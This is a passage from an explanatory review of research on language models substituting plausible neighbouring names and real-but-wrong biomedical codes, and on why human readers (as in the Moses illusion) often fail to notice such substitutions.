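An older explanation is that individual words in the question cause the error. In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT which producer of *Gardener of Eden* also acted in *J. Edgar*. It correctly named Leonardo DiCaprio. But it also nearly always produced his name when given only the two titles and the word "actor", so the right answer did not show that it had checked either condition. When Li and colleagues replaced *J. Edgar* with a chain of descriptions, ChatGPT answered Adam Sandler. They suspect that "Eden" led it to "Adam".

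EUREQA is a benchmark of 2,991 questions in which descriptions replace names in up to five layers. Given two worked examples, GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of the hard questions with one layer and 62% of those with five. Two doctoral students averaged 95% on a sample of the five-layer questions, but they could search the database behind the questions.

Li and colleagues argue that GPT-4 relied on association because its accuracy rose with the similarity between the right answer and the names left in the question. Among questions with equally low similarity, the number of layers in the question made little difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because questions whose names lie close to the answer may also be easier for other reasons. The wrong answers are stronger evidence. In 16 of the 20 that the researchers read, GPT-4 had made a plausible but wrong substitution at an intermediate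 step. In one, it took "founder of a rocket company" to be Elon Musk when the chain required Jeff Bezos.

Li and colleagues found that putting the right name in the prompt did little to prevent such errors. They added lists of up to 20 candidates for the descriptions in 300 five-layer questions, always including the right one. GPT-4 scored 62.0% with the lists and 61.9% without them. It still had to work out which candidates fitted together, and the lists evidently did not help with that. This was the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

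### Fame as a clue

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, to compare items such as two rivers by length. They also asked separately for each river's length. The models' own figures put the rivers in the right order more often than their direct answers did, so the models often contradicted figures they could have used.

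Long rivers also tend to be famous, so it is hard to tell whether a model knows their lengths or is guessing from their fame. Lehmann and colleagues built a subset in which four clues varied independently: which item was more popular, which came first in the prompt, which name was closer in meaning to words such as "longest", and which was larger by the model's own figures. For each clue, they divided accuracy when the clue favoured the right answer by accuracy when it favoured the wrong one. The ratio for popularity was about 1.1 to 1.25. A ratio of 1.2 would mean, for example, 60% accuracy instead of 50%. The order of the names mattered most, with a ratio of almost 2 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters.

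The models seem to have treated fame as a sign of size, which is often a reasonable guess. The popularity effect is probably not a simple preference for famous names, because half of the prompts asked for the smaller item, and such a preference would have helped on one half and hurt on the other. In terms of the two directors, the model would have started with an estimate based on something real, then given it too much weight when it could have used the figures.

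Larger models did this less. When the largest models' own figures matched the truth, their accuracy rose by a factor of about 1.5, and they relied on the figures more when the two items were far apart. The smallest models made almost no such distinction. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering added 5 to 9 percentage points to their accuracy. But in many of the transcripts that Lehmann and colleagues read, the model seemed to settle on an answer and then produce numbers to support it.

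### Ambiguous names and blurred attributes

Sometimes a model has to choose between two things with the same name. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral Testing*, asked six models about 49 names, such as Apple and Jaguar, that can refer to a company or to something else. Each question asked for a property that only one reading has, such as a founding year. On average, the models answered correctly 85.4% of the time for the reading they preferred and 74.5% for the other. Their preferences correlated with the readings' popularity on Wikipedia.

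Sedova and colleagues interpret the gap as bias towards the preferred reading. But when they specified the intended reading by stating the type, as in "company Apple", the scores rose to 99.0% for preferred readings and 85.1% for the others, and the gap grew from 10.9 to 13.9 points. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from models knowing less about the less common thing, or from harder questions, since the area of a small town is more obscure than the year Apple began. The higher scores do show that models sometimes chose the wrong reading, but they did so at least as often when the preferred one was right.

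A model could also confuse the attributes of one famous subject, for example by giving a film's producer as its director. Bajpai, Masud and Chakraborty (2024), in *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models*, compared what Llama-2-70B retrieved internally for different relations, such as a film's director, producer and screenwriter. The retrieved information was more similar across relations for popular subjects than for obscure ones, which could explain the confusion. But the evidence for this difference was weak (p = 0.097, where researchers usually require less than 0.05), and they did not test whether the similarity led to such errors. They also found that smaller Llama-2 models gave less attention to a question's key words when the subject was popular. That would fit overshadowing, since the key words often distinguish one question from another.

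### Knowing both facts and still choosing wrongly

Hu and colleagues' test on similar scientists gives the best evidence on newer models, because they also checked what each model knew. For the question about Einstein and Witten, for example, they asked separately whether each man had received the Nobel Prize in Physics. Depending on the model and the amount of reasoning, 36 to 80% of the errors were on questions where the model had answered both checks correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with less reasoning passed both checks on 76% of the questions and still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those.

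Lucky guesses explain little of this. A model that guesses blindly and gives different answers to the two checks is as likely to get both wrong as both right. Claude got both wrong on only 25 of the 2,925 questions, so it can't have got both right by luck on many more than that.

Every question offered both names, but as in EUREQA, having the right name in the prompt was not enough to prevent errors. When Hu and colleagues added both scientists' full profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and in the worst setting, DeepSeek without reasoning, the error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%. The models could evidently compare two people when given the facts, but they often failed to recall the right fact when choosing between two similar names.

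Some of the errors may come from the questions themselves. If one of Gemini's descriptions fits the wrong scientist slightly better, it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. The deciding facts are also often about what someone did not do, which may be hard for models to use. GPT-5.2 also got 7 to 17% wrong on similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, so the problem is not limited to scientists.

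Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theory much like the example of the two directors. Their benchmark, TRAPQA, also includes everyday questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models say to walk, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, although the car has to get there too. In their theory, the starting advantage belongs to a pairing, such as a short distance with walking or Einstein with relativity, rather than to a name alone.

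Hu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates. In the example, this would turn the 8 into a 1, so the more frequent pairing wins almost by assumption. A looser version lets the prompt raise or lower the weight of each candidate by at most a factor $B$. The frequent pairing then still wins if its starting advantage exceeds $B^2$, provided that both pairings lead equally firmly to their answers. With the two directors, $B^2$ is 8 and the advantage is 20. Hu and colleagues could not measure either number for commercial models because the training text is secret. Their experiments therefore show the errors that the theory predicts but do not confirm the cause.

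### Replacing what a source says

Learned knowledge can also override what the prompt says. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, put wrong names into 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked eight models to summarise or rephrase them. If a text says that Confucius was an American philosopher, a faithful summary should say so too. A model that writes "Chinese" has stated a true fact but misreported the document, and a knowledgeable reader would be inclined to accept the substitution.

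Li and colleagues replaced the names in two ways. In the "soft" version, they added random noise to the numerical representation of a name and took the nearest entry in a model's vocabulary, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. In the "hard" version, GPT-4o proposed a different name of the same type. They counted an error when the original name appeared in the output and the replacement did not.

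| GPT-4o's summaries | Original name restored, as a share of all changed names | As a share of changed names that the summary mentioned in either form |
|---|---|---|
| Soft changes, all names | 5.35% | 32% |
| Soft changes, first quarter of the text | 11.81% | 41% |
| Soft changes, last quarter of the text | 0.97% | 21% |
| Soft changes, names central to the topic | 20.51% | 43% |
| Hard changes, all names | 2.11% | 10% |
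| Hard changes, names central to the topic | 7.04% | 10% |

The first column gives the published rates. They look low mainly because a summary leaves out most names, so the second column divides them by the share of names the summary kept. Names early in the text seem about 12 times as likely to be restored as late ones in the first column, but only about twice as likely in the second. Most of the gap in the first column arises because summaries draw more on the beginning of a text.

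The hard changes are closer to plausible neighbours than the soft ones, because the soft method replaces even a long name with a single vocabulary entry, which may look like a typing error that any editor would fix. Even the hard figures may be somewhat high, because some of the restored names may have come from elsewhere in the same text. When Li and colleagues left out names that occurred more than once in a text, the rate for early names fell from 4.39% to 1.67%.

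Within the GPT-4o and Llama families, larger models restored more names. With soft changes, the rate was 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.4% for GPT-4o. It was 1.9% for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 4.8% for the one with 8 billion. This pattern is consistent with a model having to know the truth before it can restore it. But size doesn't fully explain the differences, because o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest rate at 7.7%.

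A short instruction to use only the given text cut the error rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by about half. Part of the problem is therefore that a request to summarise leaves it unclear whether the model should correct mistakes. The remaining errors are better evidence that learned knowledge overrides the prompt, because the instruction had removed that ambiguity.

### A test that could decide between the accounts

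The accounts are hard to separate because a famous name usually occurs more often overall, is the answer to more questions with similar wording, and appears beside more of the words a question might contain. Existing tests on commercial models cannot distinguish between these accounts without access to the training text.

Researchers could test why a model chooses the neighbour by training the same model on several versions of an invented text. Each version would name a film's director the same number of times, but would give a rival director a different advantage.

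| What the rival has 20 times as much of | Account that predicts more errors |
|---|---|
| Mentions in texts unrelated to films | A general pull towards famous names |
| Statements that share the question's wording and have the rival as their answer | Knowledge overshadowing |
| Appearances beside the film's title, for example as its producer | Shortcuts from associated words |

The researchers would then ask each model who directed the film, both as an open question and with the two names supplied. They would also ask about each director separately, as Hu and colleagues did, to check whether the model had learned the fact. If errors rose only in the second version, for example, that would favour overshadowing over the other two accounts.

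Adding the sentence that names the right director to the prompt would then separate failures of recall from failures to use evidence. If the errors disappeared, as they nearly did with the scientists' profiles, the model had failed to recall the fact. If many remained, as with the altered Wikipedia texts, the model was giving too little weight to the prompt. The researchers should repeat this with models of several sizes, because the predictions conflict most on the effect of size. Zhang and colleagues' law implies that larger models make more errors, while Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that larger models make better use of the facts they have.

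## What happens when the answer is a code?

When the answer is a code, models often get it wrong, and most of the wrong codes are real codes for something else. Codes are useful for studying substitution errors because a program can check whether each answer is exactly right and, if not, whether the wrong code exists. That second check is harder with people's names.

Many codes in biology and medicine come from ontologies, which are organised lists of the concepts in a field. Each concept has an identifier, a code that computers use to match records. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) covers about 19,000 signs and symptoms of disease, and its identifier for tremor is HP:0001337.

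The digits in a Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) code don't describe the symptom or sign it stands for. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *From memorization to generalization*, call such identifiers arbitrary and contrast them with gene symbols like TP53, which is short for "tumor protein p53". Someone who reads TP53 beside the name of an unrelated gene may notice the mismatch, but a wrong HPO code gives no such clue. For example, HP:0001250 means seizure and HP:0001251 means ataxia, or poor coordination. If a model gave the first code for a patient with ataxia, the code would have the right format and belong to a real neurological sign.

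### Models know the terms better than the codes

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, for the codes of 18,988 HPO terms. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama got 9.3%. They also asked for the codes of 4,023 terms for parts of the cell from the Gene Ontology, a similar list that describes what genes do. GPT-4o got 17.8% of those right and Llama got 16.7%.

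Biomedical papers use these terms far more often than their codes. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) searched PubMed Central, a free archive of such papers, and found that an HPO term appeared about 22,000 times on average and its code once. GPT-4 gave the right code for 8% of the HPO terms, 33% of the Gene Ontology terms and 46% of the protein names from UniProtKB, a protein database. (The paper's summary table lists 67% and 53% for the last two, but these are the error rates.) In all three vocabularies, accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the code appeared (0.31 to 0.33) than with how often the term appeared (0.03 to 0.14).

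GPT-4 did far better on gene symbols, getting 95% right. The symbols abbreviate the gene names, and they also appear about 11,000 times each in the archive, so this result can't show which advantage mattered more.

Hier and colleagues tested nine features that might predict failure. Four describe use: how often the term and the code appear in papers, whether anyone has used the term to annotate a disease or a protein, and how many times. The other five describe the length of the term, the digits of the code and the term's place in the ontology. The features that describe use of the code were mostly the strongest predictors. The models got only 0.3% right among the 40% of HPO terms that had never been used to annotate a disease. GPT-4o's overall score implies it got roughly 15% of the used terms right. More than half of the errors were still on terms that people do use.

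Models also did better on HPO codes that begin with three zeros. Hier and colleagues suspect this is because the models split these codes into tokens consistently. Low numbers may also belong to older terms, which have had longer to spread online.

### Most wrong codes are real

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) asked four models for codes from the Gene Ontology, the anatomy ontology Uberon, the disease classification ICD-10 and the general database Wikidata. They then checked whether the wrong codes the models gave exist. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best of the four. The last column measures how similar the wording of the right term is to that of the term whose code GPT-4 gave, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical words).

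| Vocabulary | Right code | Invented code | Real code for something else | Average word overlap when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 12.7% | 6.7% | 80.6% | 0.34 |
| Uberon | 1.3% | 15.7% | 83.0% | 0.03 |
| ICD-10 | 37.5% | 18.9% | 43.6% | 0.01 |
| Wikidata | 0.7% | 15.0% | 84.2% | 0.01 |

Real codes made up 70% of the wrong answers for ICD-10 and 92% for the Gene Ontology. Only about 1 in 230 seven-digit numbers is a Gene Ontology code, so GPT-4 was not writing digits at random. It may have produced real codes so often partly because it stayed within ranges of numbers that contain many of them.

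The word overlap matters because a real code for an unrelated concept would be a random error, not a substitution. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of their four distinct words, so their overlap is 0.5. On the Gene Ontology, GPT-4 averaged 0.34, well above the 0.15 for Pythia-12B, a much weaker model that almost never found the right code. Some overlap arises by chance because many terms contain phrases like "regulation of", but many of GPT-4's wrong codes probably did belong to similar terms. The exact share is unknown because Bombieri and colleagues give only averages.

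The digits in GPT-4's wrong Gene Ontology codes were only slightly closer to the right ones than chance would predict. The wrong codes were 3.8 single-character changes away from the right ones on average. Most of these codes begin with two zeros, and five random digits after the zeros would differ in about 4.5 places.

The near-zero overlap for Uberon and Wikidata suggests that most of the wrong codes there were close to random. The ICD-10 figures are harder to trust. The average distance was 5.4 characters, although the tested codes had at most four digits, so almost no characters would have matched. That seems implausible for a model that got 37.5% of the codes exactly right, and differences in format may have distorted the score.

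GPT-4 also reused codes, giving only 12,308 different ones for 42,854 Gene Ontology terms. The three weaker models tended to reuse codes that are common on the web, but GPT-4 showed no such tendency.

Repeating a question does little to expose a wrong code. When Bombieri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question ten times at the least random setting, it nearly always gave the same answer. Its answers changed more when they translated the question or made token choice more random, especially for rare codes, where accuracy was lowest. They measured this over groups of 20 codes, so their results don't show how well changing answers would identify a single wrong code.

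An answer can also pair the right term with the wrong code. In *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, Hier, Do and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) asked GPT models for both the HPO term and its code. When a model made an error, the term was usually right or nearly right, while the code belonged to another HPO concept. A reviewer who reads the term has no reason to doubt such an answer, but software that processes the record will probably use the code.

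### Errors that remain when a program looks up the code

One remedy is to let the model name the term and have a program look up the code. The winning system in a 2023 contest, BioCreative VIII, did this with GPT-4. Teams had to find abnormalities in notes from children's physical examinations and give their HPO codes. The winner's F1 score was 0.82, close to the 0.84 agreement between human annotators. F1 combines the share of a system's codes that are right with the share of the right codes it found.

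A lookup prevents invented codes, but the model can still name the wrong term. In *Automatic genetic phenotype normalization from dysmorphology physical examinations*, Weissenbacher, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 105 of the winning system's errors. In 45 of them, the system found the right words in the note but chose the wrong term. The most common type of error, with 21 cases, was choosing a term broader than the right one. For "hypoplastic 3rd toe digits", the system gave "Short toe" instead of "Short 3rd toe".

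These broader terms are clear neighbours, and they are hard to recognise as errors because they are true of the child, who does have a short toe. Weissenbacher and colleagues consider such answers acceptable for some uses, but a search for patients with a short third toe would miss this child. Some of the 105 errors were not the system's fault. The analysis lists 20 mistakes in the reference answers and 12 debatable choices, although its categories overlap.

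### Training a model on the codes

Fine-tuning a model on the right codes helps with those codes but hardly at all with others. Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 600 terms from each vocabulary, then tested it on those terms and on 600 new ones. For genes, they trained it separately on readable symbols, such as TP53, and on official numbers, such as HGNC:11998 for the same gene.

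| Code | Trained terms right before | Trained terms right after | New terms corrected | New terms lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPO code | 0.5% | 21.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Gene Ontology code | 1.0% | 43.7% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gene number | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gene symbol | 79.5% | 98.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |

The lack of progress on new terms is unsurprising, because nobody could work out the code for tremor from the code for seizure. The poor results on trained terms are more striking, because the model saw each HPO pair 100 times, in five wordings, and still got 79% of them wrong. It had more trouble learning codes that rarely appear in papers. Pericharla and colleagues used one small model and one training method, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so other models or methods might work better.

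When asked for the term that belongs to a given code, GPT-4o scored 0.0% on HPO codes and 17.0% on Gene Ontology codes. Asking a model what its own code means is therefore a poor way to check the code.

### Supplying candidate codes

Retrieval works better than fine-tuning in these studies. A search program finds terms similar to the phrase and adds them to the prompt with their codes, so the model only has to choose among them. Hier and colleagues tried this with 1,820 signs and symptoms from descriptions of inherited neurological diseases. With 20 candidate terms in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 85% and GPT-3.5's from 51% to 88%. Adding more candidates did not help.

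GPT-4o scored 62% without retrieval, far above its 8.8% on the whole ontology, probably because doctors' descriptions contain mostly common terms. Hier and colleagues also removed 203 phrases that an expert considered too hard to code. The scores are therefore weak evidence about accuracy on rare terms.

The search program also makes substitution errors. For "bilateral foot drop", its closest match was "Bilateral clubfoot", a different condition, while the right term, "Foot drop", scored slightly lower. Always taking the closest match gave 69% accuracy. The models could often correct such mistakes because they could distinguish the terms by meaning, even if they could not supply the codes unaided.

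de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as medical code selectors*, gave search results to 33 models and asked them to choose codes from ICPC-2, a classification for primary care. The test had 437 expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.43 without the search results and 0.70 to 0.74 with them. Always taking the first result would have given 0.80, so GPT-4o often replaced a right code with a wrong one. Most of the other models did improve on the first result, and the best, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87.

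The models rarely left an answer blank, even when no candidate fitted. In 49% of the wrong selections that de Almeida and colleagues analysed, the candidate list included a right code but the model chose another. In 35%, the expression was too vague to have a right code, and in 16%, the search had missed the right code. ICPC-2 has separate codes for chest pain from the heart, the muscles and the lungs, and another for unspecified chest pain. It may not be possible to tell which one is right from a short phrase without the patient's notes.

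### Newer models

Newer models still give many wrong codes when they work from memory. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on hospital discharge summaries. The researchers marked the relevant phrases and asked the models for codes from SNOMED CT, a very large list of clinical terms.

| Model | Right code | Nonexistent code | Real but wrong code | Real codes as a share of wrong ones |
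|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 14.3% | 55.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 13.6% | 41.1% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 19.3% | 41.9% | 68% |

As with GPT-4, most of the wrong codes were real, but some may be acceptable. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing tool, and that tool produced many of the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favours their own system. A model that chose a slightly broader term than the tool would be marked wrong. "Nonexistent" means only that the code was missing from the March 2025 US edition. Some of these codes came from other editions or from LOINC, a separate list for laboratory tests and measurements.

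In one case, GPT-5.2 gave the LOINC code for the maximum size of a tumour when the text said "MCV", the average volume of red blood cells. Both are measures of size, but a record with this code would describe a tumour measurement that nobody had made.

A SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits. Between 97% and 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes the models gave were invalid, nearly always because the check digit was wrong. A short program could therefore reject almost all of them without a list of codes, but it would accept every real code given for the wrong concept. How often the models gave a nonexistent code for a concept had almost no correlation with how common the concept was (−0.04).

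Born and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which a search offered the models five candidate codes for each phrase. GPT-5.2 gave no nonexistent codes, and each Claude model gave just one, but only 16 to 20% of the models' codes matched the reference. The models had to find the phrases themselves in this test, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. The search may also have missed many correct codes because it offered so few candidates. Stronger models have come out since then and may well do better.

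### Billing codes

Hospitals use codes from ICD-10-CM, the American version of ICD-10, to record diagnoses and claim payment. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* reports F1 scores of 0.87 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.69 for Llama 3.3-70B on such codes. But the test compared only the first three characters, which give the general category. A wrong code within the right category would still count as correct, so the scores don't reflect the closest substitutions.

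In *AI-Driven Dental Procedure Coding*, a fine-tuned model still produced codes such as "CDT-K0409", which look like valid procedure codes for dental billing but don't exist. Without fine-tuning, the model often listed diagnosis codes as procedures.

A wrong billing code can change what a hospital earns. *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration* describes Taiwan's system, which pays hospitals a fixed amount for each admission, based mainly on the diagnosis codes. The paper also cites error rates of 3 to 30% for human coders, and agreement between coders as low as 60 to 80% in complex cases. When researchers check a model against past billing records, some of its apparent errors may therefore be human coders' mistakes in those records.

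## Why do readers miss a wrong name when they know the right one?

Readers miss a wrong name mainly because they check only whether it roughly fits what they remember, and a neighbour usually fits well enough. Much of the evidence comes from a question that psychologists have used since 1981: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", even when they know that the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

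Moses is a plausible neighbour of Noah, so experiments on the Moses illusion measure how well people notice substitution errors in facts they know. Researchers chose the wrong names by hand and did not use text from language models.

### How the experiments work

Erickson and Mattson published the first experiments in 1981. Speckmann (2022) describes them in *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect*. Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might contain a mistake and told them to answer those with "can't say". At the end, they asked who took the animals on the Ark and counted only the people who knew. Of these 26 people, 21 had answered "two" to the Moses question.

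That question is an extreme case. Erickson and Mattson used four such questions, and people missed the wrong name 52.3% of the time on average. The rate fell to 26.5% when people read the same material as statements and judged them true or false, according to a table of results in Büttner (2002), *Moses and the Ark*.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) used many more questions than earlier researchers. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, they gave 200 online participants 40 questions each, half of which contained a wrong name or term. Every question included the option that it could not be answered in this form, yet participants missed about 54% of the errors. Excluding facts that a participant could not recall in a later test only lowered the figure to 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

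### Explanations that failed

Reder and Kusbit tested several explanations in 1991, and Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, summarise the results.

Two findings suggest that people miss the mistake, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question the researcher meant to ask. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to ignore any mistakes and others to report them. Anyone who notices every mistake should find reporting them at least as easy as ignoring them, but participants were faster and made fewer errors when they could ignore the mistakes. The illusion also occurs when people judge whether statements are true or false, a task in which nobody needs help with a badly worded question.

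People seem to miss the wrong name even when they don't skip over it. Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud, and people who had just said "Moses" still answered "two". Reder and Kusbit showed the questions one word at a time and measured how long people spent on each word. If skipping caused the misses, people should have spent less time on the name when they missed the error, but if anything they spent more.

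Or people might not recall the right fact quickly enough. To test this, Reder and Kusbit had participants study the facts beforehand, for example that Noah took two animals of each kind on the Ark. In three experiments, this raised overall accuracy by 12 to 24 percentage points among participants who had to report mistakes. But the share of errors they missed fell only from 35% to 31% in the first two experiments combined, and from 29% to 24% in the third. Reder and Kusbit concluded that studying the facts had not helped people detect the errors, although a small benefit is possible.

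### Partial matching

The remaining explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember only until the two seem similar enough. Moses and Noah are both old men in the Bible with a story about water, so people accept Moses in Noah's place. Nixon has nothing to do with the Ark, and people notice his name at once.

Kamas and colleagues describe memory as a network of linked ideas. Each word in the question activates the ideas linked to it, and people accept the question if enough of this activation reaches the story of the Ark. "Animals", "Ark" and "Moses" all contribute to it. Such loose matching is usually sensible, because people seldom encounter a fact worded exactly as they learned it.

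Reder and Kusbit reached this explanation by ruling out others, so they may have overlooked an alternative. But experiments on a different kind of mistake also suggest that people examine a word less closely when it suits the scene. In 1993 Barton and Sanford asked where the survivors of a crash should be buried. In Büttner's table, 26 to 46% of people noticed the problem when the question described a plane crash, compared with 73 to 93% when it described a bicycle crash. People expect to hear about burials after a plane crash, which seems to make them less careful about who is being buried.

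### Closer neighbours are harder to notice

If partial matching is right, people should miss a wrong name more often the closer it is to the right one. Van Oostendorp and de Mul tested this in 1990 by asking people to judge Dutch statements as true or false. Van Oostendorp and Kok ran a similar experiment that year, and van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans ran another in 1997. All three teams checked that participants knew the facts. The figures come from Büttner's table.

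| Experiment | Missed when the wrong name was close | Missed when it was more distant |
|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul | 29% | 16% |
| Van Oostendorp and Kok | 30% | 17% |
| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues | 25% | 10% |

These experiments directly support the claim that people notice substitution errors less often than other errors. The same readers, doing the same task, missed close names about twice as often as distant ones. But the experiments compared only real names. Partial matching suggests that an invented name would stand out because it has no links in memory, but the experiments did not test that.

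Close and distant names can also differ in other ways, such as how famous they are, so Van Oostendorp and Kok created links themselves. Before the test, they taught some participants to respond to a word from the statement with the wrong name. This raised the share of errors missed from 17% to 32% for distant names and from 30% to 44% for close ones. The short learning task made distant names about as hard to notice as close names were without it.

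Names that often appear together may mislead both models and readers. Ni and colleagues found that models were more confident in a wrong director or singer who often appeared in the same documents as the film or song. Readers who follow films have probably also seen the wrong director's name alongside the film's. If so, a model's most confident errors may be among the hardest for a knowledgeable reader to notice, but this is a guess based on two separate lines of research.

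A shared surname also makes errors harder to notice. Shafto and MacKay (2000), in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, asked people about the famous line that Louis Armstrong spoke on the moon. Büttner's table gives these catch rates for their two experiments:

| Wrong name | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the right one | 91% | 91% |
| Same surname | 77% | not given |
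| Related in meaning | 67% | 70% |
| Same surname and related in meaning | not tested | 51% |

Substituting Lyndon Johnson for Andrew Johnson is an example of the last kind, since both became president after an assassination. The MacIsaac case was similar, because the two men shared a surname and apparently came from the same part of Canada. Shafto and MacKay did not check what participants knew, so some of the misses may reflect ignorance. Büttner also argues that "Armstrong" alone is a perfect match for the moon landing, so a shared surname is more than a similarity in sound.

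### Noticing more or objecting more

A reader can catch more errors by getting better at telling wrong names from right ones, or by objecting more often to both. Psychologists call the ability to tell them apart sensitivity. The response criterion is how much doubt a reader needs before objecting.

Suppose that a reader checks 100 wrong statements and 100 right ones.

| Reader | Wrong statements flagged | Right statements flagged | Sensitivity | Criterion |
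|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| More suspicious | 70 | 13 | 1.65 | 0.30 |
| Better at telling them apart | 60 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.81 |

The suspicious reader has the highest catch rate, but has gained it by flagging more of everything. The standard formulas for sensitivity, $d'$, and the criterion, $c$, make this visible:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

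$H$ is the catch rate and $F$ is the share of correct statements the reader flags. The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.05)$ is −1.64. A lower criterion means the reader objects more readily.

A high catch rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many correct items people flagged. For example, Brédart and Modolo found in 1988 that people missed 34.1% of the errors when a sentence stressed another word, but only 9.2% when it began "It was Moses who". Kamas and colleagues point out that the experiment had no matching sentences with the correct name, beginning "It was Noah who". The wording may have made people suspicious of any name in that position.

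### Attempts to make readers notice

Kamas and colleagues measured both kinds of change in four sets of experiments, mostly with students at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, participants first studied the facts, some with the key name in capitals. This did not reliably increase sensitivity, and people still missed 24 to 33% of the errors, although they had read the right name earlier in the same session. The other experiments gave the following results.

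| Change | Errors caught | Correct questions flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only look for errors and do not answer | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | No reliable change |
| Key name in capitals | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | Slightly higher |
| Key name in capitals, known facts only | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% | Slightly higher |
| A question just before it about what sets the wrong name apart | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | Higher |

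The experiment in the first row matters most for reviewers. Kamas and colleagues had some people look for errors without answering the questions. These people caught more errors, but largely because they objected more often overall. By the formula above, the average rates give them a sensitivity of about 1.5, against 1.4 for people who also answered, so being busy answering seems to explain little of why people miss errors. People who only looked for errors also took about a second longer per question.

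Even when capitals drew attention to the wrong word, people missed about a quarter of the errors. Kamas and colleagues report a small gain in sensitivity, using a measure that does not assume a normal curve. Applying the formula above to the average rates gives a gain for known facts but none in the other experiment, so the effect is weak at best. Most of the improvement seems to come from a lower criterion.

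The change in the last row raised sensitivity without making people more suspicious. Before the question about the Ark, participants answered one such as "What sea did Moses part?", which reminded them of something true of Moses but not of Noah. When the earlier question was about something the two men share, people caught no more errors than after an unrelated question. Reviewers might benefit similarly from recalling one or two other facts about each person in a text, but these experiments did not test that as a review method.

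Asking people to be careful helps them catch errors. In a study by Van Jaarsveld and colleagues, participants told to be both fast and accurate missed 32.9% of the errors, while those told only to be accurate missed 18.3%. The second group also objected to more of the correct questions.

#### Money

Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss errors because they don't try hard enough. They paid some of 613 students up to 30 cents for each right answer and deducted the same amount for each wrong one. These students could earn up to €12 this way, and answering "don't know" cost nothing. The table compares students who received no such payments with those with the most at stake.

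| Average number out of 20 | No money at stake | Most money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 8.92 | 7.78 |
| Errors caught | 8.75 | 9.13 |
| "Don't know" on questions with an error | 1.75 | 2.37 |
| Correct questions flagged | 2.22 | 2.20 |

The students with the most money at stake missed about one fewer error, but more than half of that drop came from answering "don't know" more often. The increase in errors they caught was too small to be reliable. The money seems to have made students avoid risky answers without much improving their ability to spot errors.

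#### Expertise

Knowing a subject well helps readers notice errors. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, asked graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields. One question was in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but they still missed some, even when the errors were bold and underlined.

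Lack of knowledge explains this less well than it explains the original illusion, because a historian has come across the gold rush many times. Cantor and Marsh suggest that even experts often judge truth by shortcuts instead of retrieving the fact. More knowledge may not always help. Speckmann describes a 2014 experiment by Umanath and colleagues in which older adults missed more errors than younger ones. Older adults have had longer to learn such facts, and stronger links in memory may produce a partial match sooner, though other changes that come with age could also explain the result.

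#### Harder-to-read text

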